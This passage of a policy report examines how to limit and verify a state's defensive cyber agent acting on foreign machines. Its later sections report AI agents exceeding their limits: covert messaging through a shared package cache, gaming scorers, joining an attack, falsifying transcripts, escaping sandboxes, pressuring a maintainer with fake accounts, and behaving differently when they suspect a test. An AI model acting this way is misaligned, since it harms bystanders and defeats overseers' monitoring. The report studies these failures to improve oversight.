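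Yamaguchi recommends the FBI's testing as an example for Japan when it acts on foreign machines. An agent could observe the same limits, but it could not do the preparation in seconds. The United States and its allies publicly warned about Volt Typhoon in May 2023, more than six months before the warrant. When an agent meets new malware, no test results exist, and a guard with the scope set out above would not act. The FBI also had a judge with authority over routers in the United States, but no judge in A has authority over routers in B.

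### Stuxnet's configuration check

A limit on effect does not necessarily limit where software goes. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, contained two attack routines. Langner (2013) found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the more complex one took hold only on Siemens controllers whose configuration matched the system protecting the centrifuges at Natanz. It would not have taken hold in a factory that used the same controllers for something else.

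Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 40% of them outside Iran, and found infections in more than 155 countries. The check limited which controllers Stuxnet sabotaged, but not which computers it infected. Owners of computers that escaped sabotage still had to find and remove the malware. Under the African Union's rule, each infection by a state would count as unauthorised access.

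A copy of Stuxnet on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. This kind of limit slows the spread but doesn't cap the total. If each newly infected computer passes the malware to one new stick, infections triple every round, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049. A cap would need a shared count, which copies can't keep once they lose contact with one another. An agent that doesn't copy itself and sends every command through the guard is much safer.

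Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted Stuxnet's wider spread as necessary, because the computers they needed to reach were probably not connected to the internet. For the same reason, they built everything needed for the sabotage into the malware itself. A stop command might never have reached copies on those computers, but an end date works without a connection. Stuxnet's end date came about two years after the malware was discovered, too late to prevent most of the spread.

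The configuration check also depended on detailed knowledge of the target, whereas State A knows almost nothing about the server in C. Symantec thought that the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months.

### The digital emblem

Limits on an agent's targets would be easier to enforce if protected systems could identify themselves. Since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been studying a *digital emblem*, a computer equivalent of the red cross on a hospital roof. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, nearly four years of consultations led to a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem. It uses a digital signature to show that a system is protected under international humanitarian law. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend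 its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the emblem would cover civilian and military health services, the ICRC, and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on requirements for digital emblems. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, requires that armed forces be able to verify a humanitarian emblem without the marked system noticing. Otherwise a target could use these checks as an early warning of attack, and forces would be reluctant to make them. A state or another competent body must authorise the emblem, so that attackers can't award themselves one. An organisation must also be able to remove its emblem without trace if it decides that the emblem attracts attacks.

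A guard could refuse any action against a system with a valid emblem. The absence of an emblem would not prove that a system is safe to act against, because a clinic may not have adopted it. Swissinfo quotes a cyber security expert who warns that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt it.

The emblem would only partly solve the problem of shared servers. The current IETF plan identifies a marked system by its domain name, but a guard may know only an IP address shared by hundreds of names. Some systems have no domain name, according to the draft, which also limits humanitarian emblems to services with solely protected purposes. If an ambulance service and a shop rent space on the same machine in C, the ambulance service could mark its own system, but the emblem probably wouldn't cover the hardware they share. The emblem is also meant for armed conflict, although A could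 set its guard to respect it in peacetime.

The digital emblem is not ready for use. The ICRC presented a prototype on 9 July 2026 and expects the next phase of testing to take several years. On the same day, La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quoted the ICRC's director-general as saying that no recognised digital emblem yet existed. That month, the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed the requirements draft as the working group's only active document, with no finished standard. The ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026), published in November, still calls the emblem a project. States would also have to write it into law, either by amending an annex to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by negotiating a new protocol. Amending the annex would be quicker, and there is a precedent for it because the annex already defines a flashing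 blue light for medical aircraft.

Until then, C could give A a confidential list of its hospitals' addresses. Such a list would be useful to an attacker, so C might be reluctant to share it.

### What a guard can't establish

A list of addresses from B avoids the errors of commercial location databases, but it can go out of date. An address also doesn't always lead to the expected machine. An attacker could set the router in B to forward incoming commands to a computer in another country, and the guard would still see an address in B. Asking the machine to identify itself helps only if the attacker hasn't prepared a false answer.

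Dependencies are even harder to check. A guard can consult a list of a server's known users, but it can't detect users missing from the list. The agent could interrupt the server's traffic for ten seconds and see whether any neighbouring websites fail, but a clinic's internal system might fail without any sign visible from outside. Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. If two routers serve a village and either one can keep it connected, disabling one may be within scope, but disabling both cuts the village off. The guard therefore has to account for what the agent has already done.

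Legal terms such as "only way", "essential interest" and "excessive" have no exact equivalent in a program, but engineers can substitute measurable conditions. For example, the guard might allow action on the server in C once isolation has failed for 30 minutes and three hours have passed since A warned C. But an agent could satisfy that rule by sending the warning to an address nobody reads. A warning can also go unread by accident, as when OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach sat in a mailbox for almost 36 hours.

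Requiring C to acknowledge the warning would close that gap, but C could then prevent any action by staying silent, even if it had no intention of helping. A person has to judge whether C is refusing, is unable to act or hasn't seen the message. The guard can't do this, but it can enforce the decision by accepting a signed approval from that person that covers one server and one action for a few hours.

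## Checking that the limits hold

B and the officials in A who approve the agent will want evidence that it stays within its scope before it is given access to B's routers. That evidence has to support three claims: the guard enforces its rules, the rules express the scope that A and B intended, and the information the guard relies on is correct.

Suppose the agreement protects emergency services. A programming error might let the agent act on a fire station on the list of protected addresses. The rules might protect only public bodies, and so not cover a private ambulance company. Or B's list might still show a fire station's new address as a household's because the station changed its internet provider last week. The people who lose their connection can't tell these cases apart, but engineers need a different check for each.

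### Formal proof

Formal proof works best for the claim that the guard enforces its rules. Engineers describe the guard mathematically, state a property it should have, and write a proof that software such as Lean checks step by step. For A's guard, the property might be that it allows an action only if the checks on owner, place, action, effect, duration and rate have all passed, whatever the proposal and whatever the guard's records contain.

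A proof that a limit holds covers every case, including those that testers never run. Suppose the limit is five routers in the first hour, the counter stands at four, and two copies of the agent each propose to clean another router at the same instant. The guard reads four for the first copy and allows the action. Before raising the counter, it reads four for the second copy and allows that action too, so the agents clean six routers. Testers might run the guard for months without hitting this timing, but nobody could complete the proof until engineers had made reading and raising the counter a single step.

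Such proofs used to take a lot of work. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. AI has since made this kind of work much faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the AI company's new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. AI should easily manage a proof for a guard with six rules, so deciding what to prove is now the harder job.

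A proof doesn't show that the rules express what A and B intended. Under the scope for home routers, blocks lapse after 24 hours, but if the agent renews a block every day, a household could lose those ports for months without the guard breaking a rule. Engineers can use the same tools to look for such unintended results, but only those that somebody thinks to check for. For example, they could check whether any permitted sequence of actions keeps a router blocked for a week. The software would find the daily renewals, and people would have to decide whether to forbid them.

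A proof assumes that B's list of addresses is correct and that the agent has no way around the guard. B's digital signature confirms that B issued the list, but B may have made a mistake in it.

That assumption can fail in ways that engineers don't foresee. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test with agents that it meant to isolate from one another, but all of them could install software from a shared repository. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents used the repository as a message board by creating directories in its cache. They needed only the permissions they already had for installing software. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. A proof that each agent's enclosure enforced its own rules would not have ruled this out unless somebody had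 thought to include the repository.

### Simulated networks

Testing can show whether the rules give acceptable results on a realistic network. The CAGE Challenges, competitions run by defence researchers from the Five Eyes countries, are among the best-known public tests for defensive agents. In the second challenge, an agent protects a small organisation's network. It loses 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the most important server. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts the machine's users. The score therefore measures harm to the agent's own side, whether the attack or the defence causes it.

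The fourth challenge, from 2024, adds a contractor's network where the attacker starts. The defensive agents can't change anything on the contractor's machines. They can block traffic from the network, but they lose points if this stops users from reaching services. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim models an attacker spreading through one organisation's network. None of these tests measures whether an agent would spare a dental practice that shares a server with the attacker in C.

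A test for the hospital example would need to include bystanders, such as 1,000 household routers in B, some running software that A has never tested, and a server in C with 30 customers, one of them an ambulance service that can't be detected from outside. The location database would contain errors, and one router would secretly forward commands to another country. The testers would know all this, but the guard would have only the information available to it in service. The testers would count the commands that reached machines outside the scope and the minutes for which each bystander lost service. They would also count the permitted actions that the guard wrongly refused, since otherwise a guard that refused everything would get a perfect score.

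Results from such a network apply only partly to real networks, because its machines depend on one another only in the ways its builders thought of. They would probably leave out cases like the Portuguese hosting provider that unknowingly rented an address on Italy's blocklist. A could supplement the simulation by running the agent on real alerts while the guard blocks every action, and having reviewers check what the agent tried to do. This would provide real attacks and address data, but it wouldn't show what a deletion does to a router.

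Tests can also harm bystanders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. A simulation for an agent that acts abroad therefore needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, and someone has to check that barrier too.

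### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose A runs 1,000 independent trials and the agent never breaches its scope. If the probability of a breach in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest rate that A can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 trials produce no breaches, the true breach rate may be zero, but the results are also compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 breaches in 10,000 actions. For any large number of trials without a breach, *n*, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. A single breach in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

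A might want a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a breach. The breach rate per action would then have to be about 0.0005% or lower, and showing that at 95% confidence would take roughly 584,000 trials without a breach. A could run that many in simulation, but they would have to be independent. If the 1,000 trials used only 20 network layouts, and the agent always behaved the same way on a given layout, A would really have 20 trials, and the upper limit on the breach rate would be about 14%.

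The calculation also assumes that testers notice every breach. If they noticed only 80%, the upper limit on the breach rate after 1,000 trials with no detected breaches would be about 0.37%. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the rates of cheating it detects in AI models as lower bounds because its monitoring software may miss some attempts.

Strictly, the count starts again whenever A changes the model. That is awkward for a defensive agent that learns while in service, like the one *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes. An agent that passed its tests in January may behave differently by March. A could stop the agent from learning between tests, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to new attacks.

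Even these figures are optimistic when there is an adversary. Suppose one router configuration in 10,000 makes the guard fail. A thousand trials with randomly chosen routers would miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who finds that configuration can put it on every relay, and the guard will then fail every time. Testers can reduce this risk by using AI agents to help search for such weaknesses, but some may remain even if the testers find none.

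### How well agents kept to their limits in 2026

The evidence from 2026 comes from tests of general AI models, usually with some safeguards switched off, not from deployed defensive agents. It still shows what capable agents do when a limit gets in the way of a goal.

The intruders that Hugging Face detected in July were agents from the OpenAI test. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so released models may behave better.

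In a British test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

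Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. Asking an agent what its scope is therefore isn't an adequate check, because the agent may answer correctly and still act outside that scope.

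*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of its enclosure in controlled tests. Help Net Security (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened enclosure, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

These scenarios gave the model an opportunity to break out, so 3.1% isn't a forecast of how often an agent would breach its scope abroad. But if an agent did propose something outside its scope in 3.1% of cases, a guard that wrongly allowed 1% of those proposals would reduce breaches to about 3 in 10,000 cases. That estimate holds only if the agent's out-of-scope proposals are no more likely than others to fall into gaps in the guard. An agent that searched for those gaps, as the agents in the OpenAI test did,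 would breach its scope more often.

Low violation rates in tests call for caution because a model that recognises a test may adjust its answers to appear safer, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

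Suppose, for illustration, that an agent suspects a test in 96% of trials, and that it breaches its scope in 1% of those trials and in 50% of the rest. Its overall breach rate in testing would be 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 3%. If it never suspected a test in service, its breach rate there would be 50%. Nothing indicates that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but an average of about 3% can't rule it out.

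Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, since Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it took them for simulations. A model's suspicion may make no difference if it is just as strong in service as in testing, so evaluators need to know whether the model can tell the two apart and whether it then behaves differently. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined four earlier models' ability to distinguish tests from real use. For Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts but didn't estimate how it changed the model's behaviour.

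This problem affects tests of the agent much more than tests of the guard, because a guard that applies fixed rules behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it. A tester can feed it millions of hostile proposals without waiting for the agent to produce them.

### Legal review before release

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, the weapons-law specialists Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland divide the review of autonomous cyber software into nine parts. Reviewers begin with the software's design and performance, including how it makes decisions and how people can override it. They then establish its normal or expected use, decide whether it counts as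 a new weapon, and compare that use with the relevant law.

A weapons review could be a good time to examine all three claims about the guard together. But each state decides what counts as a weapon, and an agent that only deletes malware may not qualify. When Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021, the protocol had 174 parties, but only a few governments had publicly confirmed that they reviewed cyber capabilities. Tattersall and Copeland name Britain, Australia and the United States, which isn't a party.

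A state also doesn't need to review software that it doesn't intend to use in armed conflict, and Tattersall and Copeland give domestic law enforcement as an example. An agent used under the new law-enforcement powers in Japan, Germany or the United States might therefore enter foreign machines without a weapons review, although a government could still choose to carry one out.

Even where the duty applies, reviewers need only consider normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. For a defensive agent, they should count deception by an attacker as part of normal use. Tattersall and Copeland also expect most cyber capabilities to be custom-made for one task, which narrows the review. But a defensive agent chooses its targets after the review, so reviewers would have to approve a type of target machine and a list of actions, then repeat the review whenever A adds an action or replaces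 the model.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log can show afterwards whether the limits held, if nobody has altered it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if that entry is changed. An altered entry therefore no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An operator could still hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so A would have to send the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps every hour. A could then change only the entries made since it last sent a hash without being caught.

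Hash chains are well established, and web browsers already rely on related public logs to expose falsely issued website certificates. But a hash chain protects only what the software wrote down, and cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. In the OpenAI test, agents worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The guard should therefore write the log itself, from the commands it actually sends.

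Reviewers also have to search the right logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

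### What an ally could check

B can't expect A to reveal how its agent breaks into machines or which attackers it is watching. B could still ask for shared tests, an inspection of the guard, and disclosure after the event.

In a shared test, B's engineers could write some of the cases and keep them secret until test day. They would submit proposals to the guard and see which ones it allowed, without learning how the agent carries out a deletion. Civilian bodies have begun to cooperate on testing AI in general. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on good evaluation practice and to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Neither arrangement specifically covers defensive agents, and no shared test of limits on action abroad is publicly known.

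An inspection could go further, because the guard holds rules, address lists and counters but needn't contain the secret tools. B's engineers could read its code and check the proof with their own copy of Lean. They would then need to know that A uses the program they inspected. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, and B could compare that with the inspected version. Even so, B would learn only about the machine A showed it, and A might have another agent with no guard.

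B could partly check this with its own records. If A declared which addresses its agent uses, internet providers in B could count the connections from them and compare the total with A's log. If the log showed 50 actions and a provider had recorded 53, A would need to explain the difference. But Kott wants a defensive agent to hide its actions and use camouflage so that malware can't find and destroy it. A leak of the declared addresses would make the agent easier to find, and B's providers wouldn't recognise traffic that A sent from other addresses.

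No publicly known agreement lets one state inspect the guard on another's defensive agent. The closest examples are outside reviews of AI companies, on terms that the companies largely set. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack. They saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. A government would probably insist on at least as much control over a review of its military software.

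Disclosure afterwards is the most developed of the three, at least among civilian organisations. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, OpenAI had outside advisers validate its key findings, and the British institute published a report on its own test in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. These disclosures concern failed tests, which are much easier to admit than a covert operation in another country.

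Logs could make disclosure between states easier to trust. If state A arranges its log entries in a tree of hashes and publishes the single hash at the top, it can later show state B one entry without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, B would need only that entry and about 20 hashes to confirm that it was in the log when A published the top hash and hasn't been changed since. B still couldn't confirm that A had logged everything it did.

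C has no standing agreement with A, so it has no right to test or inspect anything, and it can ask for a log entry only if it already suspects A.
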